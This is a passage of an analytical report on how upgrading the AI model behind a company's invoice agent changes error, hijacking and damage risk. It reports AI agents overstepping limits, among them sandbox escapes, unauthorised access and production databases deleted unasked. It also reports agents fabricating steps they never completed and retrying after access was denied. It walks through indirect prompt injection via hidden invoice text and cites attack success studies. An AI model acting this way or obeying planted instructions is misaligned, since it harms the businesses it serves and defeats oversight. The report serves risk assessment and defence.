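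Other flips come from the format of requests and answers. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that some replacement models rejected settings their predecessors had accepted, so changing the model's name was not enough to restore service. In one of the applications, the error-handling code hid the retired model's failure by identifying every dog as a golden retriever. A model can also give a wrong result in the right format. In 18% of the failures under Yu and colleagues' longer prompt, the newer model reasoned correctly and then gave a score that contradicted its reasoning. An invoice agent could likewise explain the correct amount and enter a different one.

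The people who check a new model's work may still be looking for the old model's mistakes. *Two Truths and A Lie* (2026) found that GPT-5 detected more faults in software requirements than GPT-4o, but had a higher rate of false alarms (24%, compared with 15%). A reviewer who had learned to look for missed faults would also need to look for invented ones. Similarly, a clerk who knows that the old invoice agent misread smudged scans may pay little attention to clean ones.

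This could cancel the benefit of an upgrade. Suppose a new model cuts the invoice agent's errors from 1,000 a year to 600, and 270 of those are new errors (negative flips), the same proportion as in the table of 1,000 invoices. Suppose also that the department's checks still stop nine in ten of the familiar errors but only half of the new ones. Then 33 familiar errors and 135 new ones get through, or 168 in total, compared with 100 before the upgrade. To let through no more errors than before, the department would have to catch about three-quarters of the new ones.

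### When negative flips matter

The 27 flips in the department's test could be invoices that the agent needlessly passes to a clerk, which would add a few hours of work, or payments of €4,000 each to the wrong account, which would cost €108,000 before any recovery. The new model also fixes 67 invoices, so the upgrade reduces losses overall unless the average flip costs more than about two and a half times as much as the average error the new model fixes. Flips could be that much more expensive if the old model's mistakes were mostly needless referrals and the new model's are mostly wrong payments.

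A new release can be better for some uses and worse for others. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5, but its score for not overwriting a user's existing data was lower, at 0.83 compared with 0.88. A firm that uses the model to answer questions would probably benefit from upgrading, but one that lets it edit shared files might not.

Flips can also cluster. If all 27 invoices come from one small supplier that uses an unusual layout, that supplier may go unpaid for months, while the department's average accuracy will still be higher than before. A compatibility gate can set separate limits for different kinds of error, such as up to 50 extra referrals per 1,000 invoices but no new payments to the wrong account.

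## Are more capable models harder to hijack with planted instructions?

Negative flips are accidents, such as a new model misreading an ordinary invoice. An outsider can also cause errors on purpose by planting instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

Suppose a fraudster emails the finance department a PDF that looks like a bill from a regular supplier. The fraudster has added a note at the bottom of the page, in white type that a clerk would not see, telling the AI agent that processes the bills that the supplier has changed banks and asking for payment to a new account. The agent has to read the whole document to process it, and if it treats the note as an instruction from the department, it will send the money to the fraudster.

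The attack can work because a model receives the department's prompt, the purchase order and the invoice as one stream of text. Conventional software can keep commands and data apart, but a language model relies on its training to tell which text to obey, and sometimes gets this wrong. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it described prompt injection as "far from a solved problem", particularly as models take more actions in the real world.

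Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the model do what the attacker wants. In the loss formula, this is the chance that the model follows the instructions planted in a malicious invoice.

### Why capability could raise or lower the rate

A more capable model is more likely to recognise that a supplier's invoice has no authority to change the payment rules. Providers also train their models to resist known attacks. But a model that follows instructions more fully may also follow an attacker's more fully, and is more likely to complete the task. A weak invoice agent might obey a note hidden in an invoice but fail to find the supplier record it needs to change, so the attack would count as a failure even though the model did not resist it.

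In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found signs of both effects. They built 28 simulated workplaces with 87 long tasks, planted instructions in records the agents would read, and used a program to check what had changed by the end. Of the seven models, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed the largest share of the ordinary tasks and was the easiest to hijack. Qwen3-4B, a small model, completed fewer than 40% of the ordinary tasks and had the lowest attack success rate, averaging 27% across six kinds of attack. The researchers attribute this low attack success rate to the model's weakness at following instructions.

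Newer generations still did better than older ones. On the same average, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against GPT-5, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1, and 30% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 42% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But one kind of attack, which the researchers call "reasoning criteria", worked more often against the newer models. Its success rate rose from 30% against GPT-4.1 to 45% against GPT-5, and from 33% to 63% between the two Gemini models. An upgrade can therefore make an agent safer against most attacks but easier to hijack with a particular one.

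Mou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on simulated attacks and ordinary tasks. On a separate benchmark, the success rate of attacks against the model fell from 29% to 18%, while the share of ordinary tasks it completed rose from 43% to 52%. A model can thus become more useful and harder to hijack if its developer trains it for both.

### What a public competition found

The security firm Gray Swan ran a competition with $40,000 in prizes for hijacking AI agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues reported the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which included agents that sort email, write software or operate a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user a final reply that concealed it.

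Participants hijacked every model. Their attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Models that scored higher on a test of graduate-level science questions tended to be hijacked slightly less often (correlation −0.31), but with so few models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both had science scores of around 85%, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often (8.5% vs. 4.8%). Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against larger models (1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5). This fits the idea that capability helps when the training is similar, though three models are not much evidence.

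The researchers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on the original models and two others. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison slightly favors the newer model, because some of the attacks were chosen for having succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding those could lower the older model's rate to no less than about 36%, so most of the improvement is real.

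These success rates overstate the risk to the invoice agent in one way and understate it in another. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to cause, whereas a fraudster would have to guess at both. But an attack counted only if the agent's reply concealed the action, which excluded many attacks that would have cost a real company money. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, and in about three-quarters of those cases its reply failed the concealment test. A reply that reveals a payment might help the finance department recover it, but only if somebody reads it in time.

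### What a low rate means when attackers can try again

An email costs almost nothing to send, so a fraudster can make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

**chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. That leaves a 39% chance that at least one succeeds.

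| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Nearly 100% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

Cutting the rate from 0.5% to 0.2% therefore helps against a fraudster who tries 100 times, but much less against one who tries 1,000 times.

Some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and repeating an attempt against a hard one achieves little, so real attempts are not independent. In the competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or about 320 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, they would have succeeded in about 30 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, but they succeeded in 13.

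Another test shows the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single "very strong" attack succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time, ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and 100 attempts 63%. If the attempts had been independent, the figure for 100 attempts would have been about 99%. A deployer who applies the formula for independent attempts to an average success rate will often overestimate the chance that a persistent attacker gets through at least once.

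The formula can also underestimate the damage after the first success. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had already beaten a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. A fraudster who sees the payment from one invoice arrive can send twenty more with the same wording, and each would then have something like a 50% chance of working instead of 0.5%. Fraudsters can also learn from failures, or use a stronger model to write new versions. But a clerk who spots one hidden note can block the sender and search for similar invoices.

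### Studies in which better models were easier to hijack

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents on 40 computing tasks, such as fixing a program or setting up a server. The study planted 56 kinds of attack in files and other material the agents would read. A language model judged whether each attack had influenced the agent, and a program separately checked for traces, such as a stolen file. The average success rate was 19.6% by the language model's judgment and 15.4% by the program's checks. The table shows five of the tested models.

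| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | Attack success, judged by a model | Attack success, checked by a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 65.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 17.6% | 15.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 92.5% | 41.9% | 36.2% |

GPT-5 was much better at the ordinary tasks than the small GPT-5-Nano, but attacks on it succeeded about three times as often. It tended to treat planted instructions as part of the job and carry them out alongside the user's request, and it still completed the user's task in 94.3% of the runs with an attack. This kind of failure would be hard to catch in an invoice agent, because the day's invoices would appear to be in order.

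GPT-5.4 completed the same share of ordinary tasks as GPT-5 but was harder to hijack, so its greater resistance probably came from something other than skill at the tasks. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the attack success rate fell by about half when the judging model scored the attacks, but by only a quarter when the program did. The program may be more accurate, since a comparison with human reviewers showed that the judging model tended to miss successful attacks.

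The newer Gemini Flash-Lite model completed more tasks than the older one but was more than twice as easy to hijack. The two models faced different numbers of attacks, so part of that gap may come from the selection of attacks, but a difference this large is a reason not to assume that the next release will be safer. Across 16 of the models, excluding GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, Nguyen and colleagues found a weak correlation of −0.28 between general knowledge scores and attack success, close to the competition's result.

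Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an attack success rate of only 3.2% in the study, but a spending limit had cut its runs short. The researchers therefore warn against treating the low figure as evidence that the model resists attacks.

An older study, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, August 2025), reports the clearest link between capability and vulnerability. It tested teams of agents that worked together on tasks such as booking travel or writing software. One agent in each team secretly tried to make the others take a harmful action. It succeeded 68% of the time with the smaller of two Llama models and 82% with the larger. With GPT-4o mini it succeeded 62% of the time, and with GPT-4.1, 75%. Models that produced better plans, articles and code were also easier to attack.

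This is weak evidence about invoices because the hostile agent ran on the same model as its victims. A more capable model therefore also made a more persuasive attacker, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Nöther and colleagues also tested something closer to indirect prompt injection by planting instructions in the output of the agents' tools. The larger Llama model was barely easier to hijack than the smaller one (31% versus 28%), and Qwen3 was much harder to hijack than the older Qwen2.5 (38% versus 59%).

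### Planted goals that resemble the real job

In most tests, the planted instruction tells the agent to do something obviously unrelated to its task. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that aim for something close to the correct result. In one example, a user asks a banking agent to set up a recurring payment of 50. A standard attack tries to make the agent change the user's password, while a near-target attack asks it to set up the same payment for 51, or to start it a day late.

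The researchers allowed each attack three attempts per task. On tasks such as answering questions from a document, standard attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.4% of cases, while near-target attacks, which asked for an incorrect answer, succeeded in 33.0%. The rates were 2.4% and 19.2% for Claude Opus 5, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest, at 0.3% and 9.6%. A Llama-based model that Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection had rates of 3.2% and 36.7%, so its training did not carry over well to near-target attacks.

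Some of the incorrect answers were trivial, such as naming only one of two hormones. When the planted goal was harmful, the rates were lower (13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.1% for Opus 5) but still higher than for standard attacks.

The gap also appeared when the models used tools. On a benchmark that includes banking, standard attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.3% of cases, and near-target attacks with an incorrect goal succeeded in 32.4%. This comparison is less fair than the one on the document tasks, because a near-target attack counted as successful once the agent made the specified tool request, while a standard attack had to produce the intended change in the simulated bank. Gong and colleagues used the same kind of check for both attacks on the document tasks, so a difference in scoring cannot explain the gap there.

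The finance department should worry most about near-target attacks, because a fraudster wants the agent to process the invoice as usual but with a different account number or a larger amount. Invoices also contain legitimate directions about where and when to pay, so the agent cannot ignore everything that resembles an instruction. Even if a provider reports a near-zero success rate for standard attacks, the department does not know how its agent would respond to a request to change one payment detail.

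### Results in recent system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, compares models from several companies on a Gray Swan benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases and against Opus 5 in 2.0%. They succeeded in 16.5% of cases against Muse Spark, the best model from another company.

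The rate hardly changed between generations of OpenAI's models, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models. By comparison, a firm that moved from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 would have cut its rate on this test by nearly two-thirds. Anthropic chose which results to publish, but the benchmark comes from an outside firm, and Claude models were also the hardest to hijack in the competition.

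Opus 5 did even better as a browser agent in Anthropic's own software. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. With a sample of that size, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2% of similar scenarios. The tests also covered Anthropic's browser product with its safeguards, so a company that builds its own invoice agent on the same model would not necessarily get the same protection.

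A more capable model may improve on one test and stay level on others. When Claude Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, it had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but Anthropic described its overall resistance to malicious attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and an earlier Mythos preview.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers tested and how they scored it.

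| Study | Attack | What counted as success | Relation to capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | People wrote instructions for an email, file or web page | Harmful action, usually with a reply that concealed it | Weak; capable models slightly safer |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Prepared attacks in files and other material | Influence on the agent, or concrete traces of harm | Weak overall; GPT-5 worse than GPT-5-Nano |
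| Mou and colleagues | Six kinds of attack in simulated records | Share of the attacker's conditions met at the end | Newer generations safer on average; a weak small model safest |
| Nöther and colleagues | Mainly a hostile agent within a team | Another agent took the harmful action | Capable models less safe |
| Gong and colleagues | Goals close to the real task | The specified error or harm, within three attempts | No comparison between generations |

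The same model can have very different attack success rates in different tests. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition, 2.5% when the organisers replayed attacks that had already worked on at least one model, and 4.7% on the benchmark of very strong attacks. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A deployer therefore cannot compare its old model's rate from one study with its new model's rate from another.

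The weak correlations across companies are also an imperfect guide for deployers, because they compare models whose providers trained them differently. A capable model with poor security training can hide any benefit of capability. A company that upgrades usually moves to a newer model from the same provider, and most of those comparisons favour the newer model, including Opus 5 over Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 over GPT-5. But GPT-5.6 Sol was no real improvement on its predecessor, and the newer Gemini Flash-Lite was worse than the older one. Deployers therefore have reason to expect somewhat more resistance after a capability jump if the provider trains for it, but they still have to check.

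The software and instructions around a model can matter as much as a model upgrade. Nguyen and colleagues found that an explicit warning against planted instructions cut the average success rate of a set of especially effective attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%. Two separate filter models reduced it only to about 44%. The warning had drawbacks for some models, and Gemma-3-12B completed noticeably fewer ordinary tasks with it. Only 22% of the attacks that had worked in the researchers' own test software still succeeded in two commercial coding tools, although some would probably have failed on a second attempt even in the test software.

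For the invoice agent, the department could also have ordinary software compare every account number with the supplier record before a payment goes out. That check would stop the payment to the fraudster's new account however convincing the hidden note was, as long as the agent could not edit the supplier record.

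## Does a more capable agent do more damage when it goes wrong?

When an agent sends money to the wrong account, whether by accident or because of a planted instruction, the loss depends on how much the agent can change and how long it continues before somebody stops it, and a better model can increase both.

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group. In the system card, Anthropic described it as the company's best-aligned model so far, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what the company intended. Anthropic also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released. It compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in greater danger because they hire the guide for harder climbs. Part of the extra danger comes from the guide's skill and part from the clients'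 choice of climb. Similarly, a deployer doesn't control the model's skill but does choose which tasks to give it.

### What the model does differently

A stronger agent can work for longer without help. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes a developer who left Opus 5.5 working overnight on six code repositories, and it stayed on task for over 18 hours. If it had made a wrong assumption in the first hour, nobody would have corrected it until morning.

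Hours are only a rough measure of how much damage an agent could do, because better models also work faster. Opus 5.5 audited and fixed a 200,000-line codebase in under three hours, a job that took Opus 5 more than 20. The number of changes an agent makes between human checks matters more. The invoice agent handles about 400 invoices per working day, so if it misunderstood a new tax rule, it could get up to 400 wrong before a daily check and 2,000 before a weekly one.

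A stronger agent may also persist when something blocks it. If an invoice has no purchase order, it might create one itself, whereas a weaker agent would pass the invoice to a clerk. Anthropic's staff mentioned this kind of overeagerness more than any other problem with the final version of Mythos Preview. The Indian Express reports that an agent at OpenAI, while gathering public data on medical spending, tried another route after an Australian government website denied it access. Chetan Arora of Monash University told the newspaper that a monitoring system should treat a new attempt after a refusal as a warning sign.

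When an agent delegates work, one mistake can be repeated many times. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system. A wrong instruction from the coordinating agent could spread to all of them. Opus 5 already delegated more readily than its predecessor, according to Anthropic's migration guide. But more capable models may also manage other agents better. Some of Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview followed up on wrong conclusions from its subagents that would have caused problems with earlier models.

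Finally, a capable model's mistakes can be more convincing. An early version of Mythos Preview sometimes fabricated steps it had not completed, and Anthropic found that the model's competence made these fabrications harder to spot, though still detectable. Similarly, the invoice agent could produce a neat payment record that cites a check it never ran.

### What the deployer then allows

An agent's reach is how much it can change or disclose with the permissions it has. If the invoice agent can only draft payments for a clerk to approve, even a persistent and convincing error costs little if the clerk catches it. The same error can cost a lot if the agent can pay up to €10,000 and edit supplier records.

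Anthropic's experience suggests that people give a model more access as they come to trust it. Because Mythos Preview seemed so reliable, the company's staff often gave it more permissions than they gave earlier models and checked in with it less often. In a separate risk report, Anthropic said that people used the model more autonomously than any earlier one. Although the company had specialists looking for problems, it admitted that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first deployed them internally.

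An agent's reach can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. Arora warned that an agent may gain access to one tool after another until it "gradually ends up doing far more than anyone originally signed off on". A finance department might raise the agent's payment limit to clear a backlog, then let it correct suppliers' addresses, and later give it access to the whole supplier record because addresses and bank details are on the same screen. Each step would save time, and none would look like a new project that needed a risk assessment.

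A more capable model can make an existing permission more dangerous. Suppose the agent's account has always been able to edit bank details, but the old model never managed to use that part of the system. A new model might, so the upgrade increases the possible loss even though the department has granted no new permissions. To judge what the new agent could do, the department needs a list of what the account allows, because a list of what the old agent did can miss actions that only the new model is able to carry out.

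### The invoice agent's loss before and after an upgrade

The following figures are invented. The agent gets 2% of its 100,000 yearly invoices wrong. Reviewers catch 90% of the errors, and each one they miss costs €200. The expected yearly loss is therefore 100,000 × 2% × 10% × €200, or €40,000. A new model halves the error rate.

| Situation | Errors | Errors missed | Loss per miss | Yearly loss |
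|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2,000 | 200 | €200 | €40,000 |
| New model, nothing else changed | 1,000 | 100 | €200 | €20,000 |
| New model, reviewers catch only 70% | 1,000 | 300 | €200 | €60,000 |
| New model, higher payment limits | 1,000 | 100 | €500 | €50,000 |
| New model, both changes | 1,000 | 300 | €500 | €150,000 |

The upgrade alone saves €20,000. Either of the other changes would cancel that saving, and together they raise the loss to nearly four times the loss with the old model. With both changes, the new model would have to get fewer than 0.27% of invoices wrong to keep the loss below the original €40,000.

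The department might still want to make the changes, because checking costs money too. At the higher payment limits, relaxing the review adds €100,000 a year in losses. If a clerk's time costs €40 an hour, that would pay for 2,500 hours of checking, or a minute and a half per invoice. Cutting more than that from each review would save money on average, though the department would have to accept larger individual losses.

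### Do reviewers check less when the model improves?

Checking less after an upgrade can be sensible. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which a reviewer becomes more likely to find an error the longer they look. A reviewer who knows the model's true error rate keeps looking until another minute costs more than it is likely to save. As long as checking is worthwhile at all, the share of cases with a missed error then depends only on the costs:

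**share of cases with a missed error = average time to find an error ÷ (cost of missing it − cost of fixing it)**

Lijo measures both checking and errors in minutes of work. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to fix and 600 to deal with later, then 0.85% of cases go out with an error, whether the model gets 5% or 20% wrong. A better model makes the work faster but no more accurate until its own error rate falls below 0.85%. Below that rate, checking takes more time than it saves.

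Suppose that a 90% catch rate was right for the old invoice agent, so that 0.2% of invoices went out wrong, and that fixing a caught error costs almost nothing. If the new model halves the error rate to 1%, reviewers can catch 80% of errors and still let through only 0.2% of invoices with errors. A 70% catch rate would be right only if the new model's error rate were 0.67%. But if the cost of a missed error also rises to €500, the formula gives a catch rate of 92%, so the department in the table should have tightened its review instead of relaxing it.

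The exact numbers depend on Lijo's assumptions about how people find errors, but under other assumptions too, reviewers who trusted a model too much were never slower and never let through fewer errors. In Lijo's main model, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are can lose nearly five times as much as one who thinks they are ten times more common.

Lijo tested part of this with AI reviewers that checked figures in AI-written briefs. When the prompt understated the error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewers checked seven fewer of the nine figures and missed an error in 22.5% of the briefs. When the prompt gave the true rate, they missed none. This matters to firms that use one model to check another, but human reviewers may behave differently.

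The experiments on people mostly compare cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. None of the experiments below followed the same reviewers through a model upgrade, so they show that people over-rely on AI but not how much an upgrade changes that over-reliance.

- In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's output on difficult questions adopted its wrong answers more often than not.
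- *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found much less over-reliance. Teams answering questions abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but the rate rose above 10% when AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer.
- In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court cases, reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, and the help they got from its correct advice outweighed the harm from the rest.

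Lijo also discusses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that looked ordinary but was just beyond the model's ability. Consultants with AI help finished faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the model too much, or they may have seen little reason to check its work because the stakes were low.

How a firm presents the AI's work also affects how much harm its errors do. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that some forms of AI help with fact-checking were the most useful when the AI was right and the most harmful when it was wrong. Showing people the AI's evidence without its verdict raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A finance department could show its clerks the invoice and the purchase order side by side before showing them the agent's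 decision. It should also be wary of telling clerks that two models agree, because they may then check less.

### Are destructive actions becoming rarer?

Anthropic's tests suggest that newer models fail less often. In one test, a model had to finish a difficult task in a simulated live system, under time pressure and with nobody to ask. Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of cases and gave up too easily in another 0.5%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card, puts the combined failure rate at 25.0% for Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. These totals include giving up, so they don't show exactly how much the rate of destructive actions fell.

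Anthropic later tested how often models went beyond their limits, using more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment. Most of the scenarios had no solution within the rules. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse.

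Alignment hasn't improved steadily. Anthropic judged the later Mythos 5 slightly worse aligned than Mythos Preview and said the newer model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal.

These tests measure how often a model misbehaves but provide much less information about the cost when it does. Since the rate fell from 39% to 3.1%, the average loss per incident would have to rise more than twelvefold before the expected loss increased, if the number of tasks stayed the same. A firm whose typical mistake went from €200 to €500 would still be far better off, but one that went from letting the model only write drafts to giving it control of the main database might not be. Anthropic bases its claim that rare failures have become more damaging on individual incidents and its own reasoning, and gives no figures for the average damage.

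Test results may also miss the worst behaviour. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting its staff use it as an agent. The most worrying actions appeared only later, during monitored use, partly because the tests had not put enough pressure on the model in long tasks. Anthropic advised its outside users not to deploy the model where reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

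### Incidents at the AI companies

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Indian Express. The latest Claude models also mention more often that they may be in a test, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

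Most of these incidents occurred inside the labs or during their partners' tests, so they are a poor basis for estimating the risk at an ordinary company, and nine in 43 is not a failure rate for business software. The Claude incidents all came from cybersecurity tests, which Anthropic and the institute ran without the safeguards in the released products. An agent that processes invoices does different work and usually has far less access.

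Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe as its four. But the transcripts came largely from its testing and training, so the search is weak evidence of what happens when customers use the models. After the disclosures, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low".

### Coding agents that control robots

An agent's reach can extend to physical objects. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had OpenAI models control a simulated robot arm in 36 tasks. In about half of the tasks, an innocent request was dangerous in the circumstances, such as switching on the power to a soldering iron resting on a wooden desk. In the others, the user wanted to do harm or an outsider had planted instructions. Sun and Zhang counted how often each agent ended in an unsafe state.

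| Model | Innocent request in a dangerous setting | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 70.6% | 72.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 91.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 82.4% | 80.0% |

None of the agents refused a task or asked for confirmation. Runs ended safely only when the agent tried the harmful action and failed. Such failures prevented harm in more than a quarter of Astra's runs at low effort, but in only about 6% at high effort. More reasoning made the agent better at completing the task but no better at noticing the danger.

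The study is small, and the rise from 70.6% to 94.1% comes from only four more unsafe runs. Raising one model's reasoning effort is also different from upgrading to a new release. The models did not follow a simple order, since Astra at low or medium effort had a lower unsafe rate than either of the others. Sun and Zhang also ran five tasks once each on a real robot arm, and all five ended in harm. In one, the user asked the agent to wipe an object, and it rubbed a wet tissue over a bare memory module.

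### Failures at customers

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live copy its customers relied on, along with the backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that the agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. Some rental companies could not find the records of people who had come to collect their cars.

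Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes an agent that ran into a credentials problem while working in a staging environment, a separate area for testing, and tried to fix it unasked. It used an access token that was meant for a limited job but had broad permissions at the cloud provider Railway. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation before the deletion, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the deleted data. The newest remaining restore point was months old.

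The model decided to delete, but the set-up around it determined how much damage that did. With a token that had narrower permissions, the deletion would have failed, and with separate backups, PocketOS might have lost only an afternoon. The written rules did not stop the agent. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) quotes a statement in which the agent listed the instructions it had broken and said that it had guessed instead of checking. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, but the case shows why deployers shouldn't rely on prompt instructions to limit what an agent can do.

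Such accidents still happen with better models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a live system for a test one and destroyed a developer's database, and that backups saved only part of the data. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a similar allegation about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to the agent's mishandling of junctions, which are folders that point to other folders.

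Weaker models can do this kind of damage too. Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database in July 2025, before any of these models existed. The customer cases are therefore better evidence about the effect of an agent's access than about the effect of its capability. They also can't show whether such accidents are becoming more or less common, because nobody publishes how often agents with the same access did no harm.

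## Can risk rise for a company that does not upgrade?

The finance department could pin its invoice agent's model, freeze the code, and keep the same permissions and checks. The agent would then keep making ordinary mistakes at about the same rate, as long as the invoices stayed similar and the provider kept serving the model. But the risk of fraud and intrusion also depends on what attackers can do, and attackers can switch to a better model whenever they like.

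A fraudster could use a stronger model to forge more convincing invoices, find a flaw in the accounting software, or break into a real supplier's mailbox and send a fake invoice from there. In an April 2026 open letter quoted by Computer Weekly, the British minister Liz Kendall warned that criminals would target "ordinary companies, of every size, in every sector".

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, eight days before the letter. It said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, and decided not to release it to the public. Instead, it gave access to more than 40 technology and infrastructure companies, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software before criminals had a similar model. According to American Banker's *Experts throw cold water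 on Anthropic's new AI model*, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of the largest Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in two ways. In the first, a model has to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve a hidden token. Before April 2025, no model could do this on AISI's expert-level tasks. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, puts Mythos Preview's success rate on those tasks at 68.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released weeks later, reached 71.4%. AISI's April post gave 73% for Mythos Preview, so it is safest to treat the two models as equals. Anthropic's restricted release therefore kept this level of skill from the public for a few weeks at most, although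 attackers who use public models have to get around their safeguards.

The second test, The Last Ones, simulated an attack on a company network. Its 32 steps run from scouting the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

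The simulated company was an easy target because nobody was watching for intruders, the network lacked common defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

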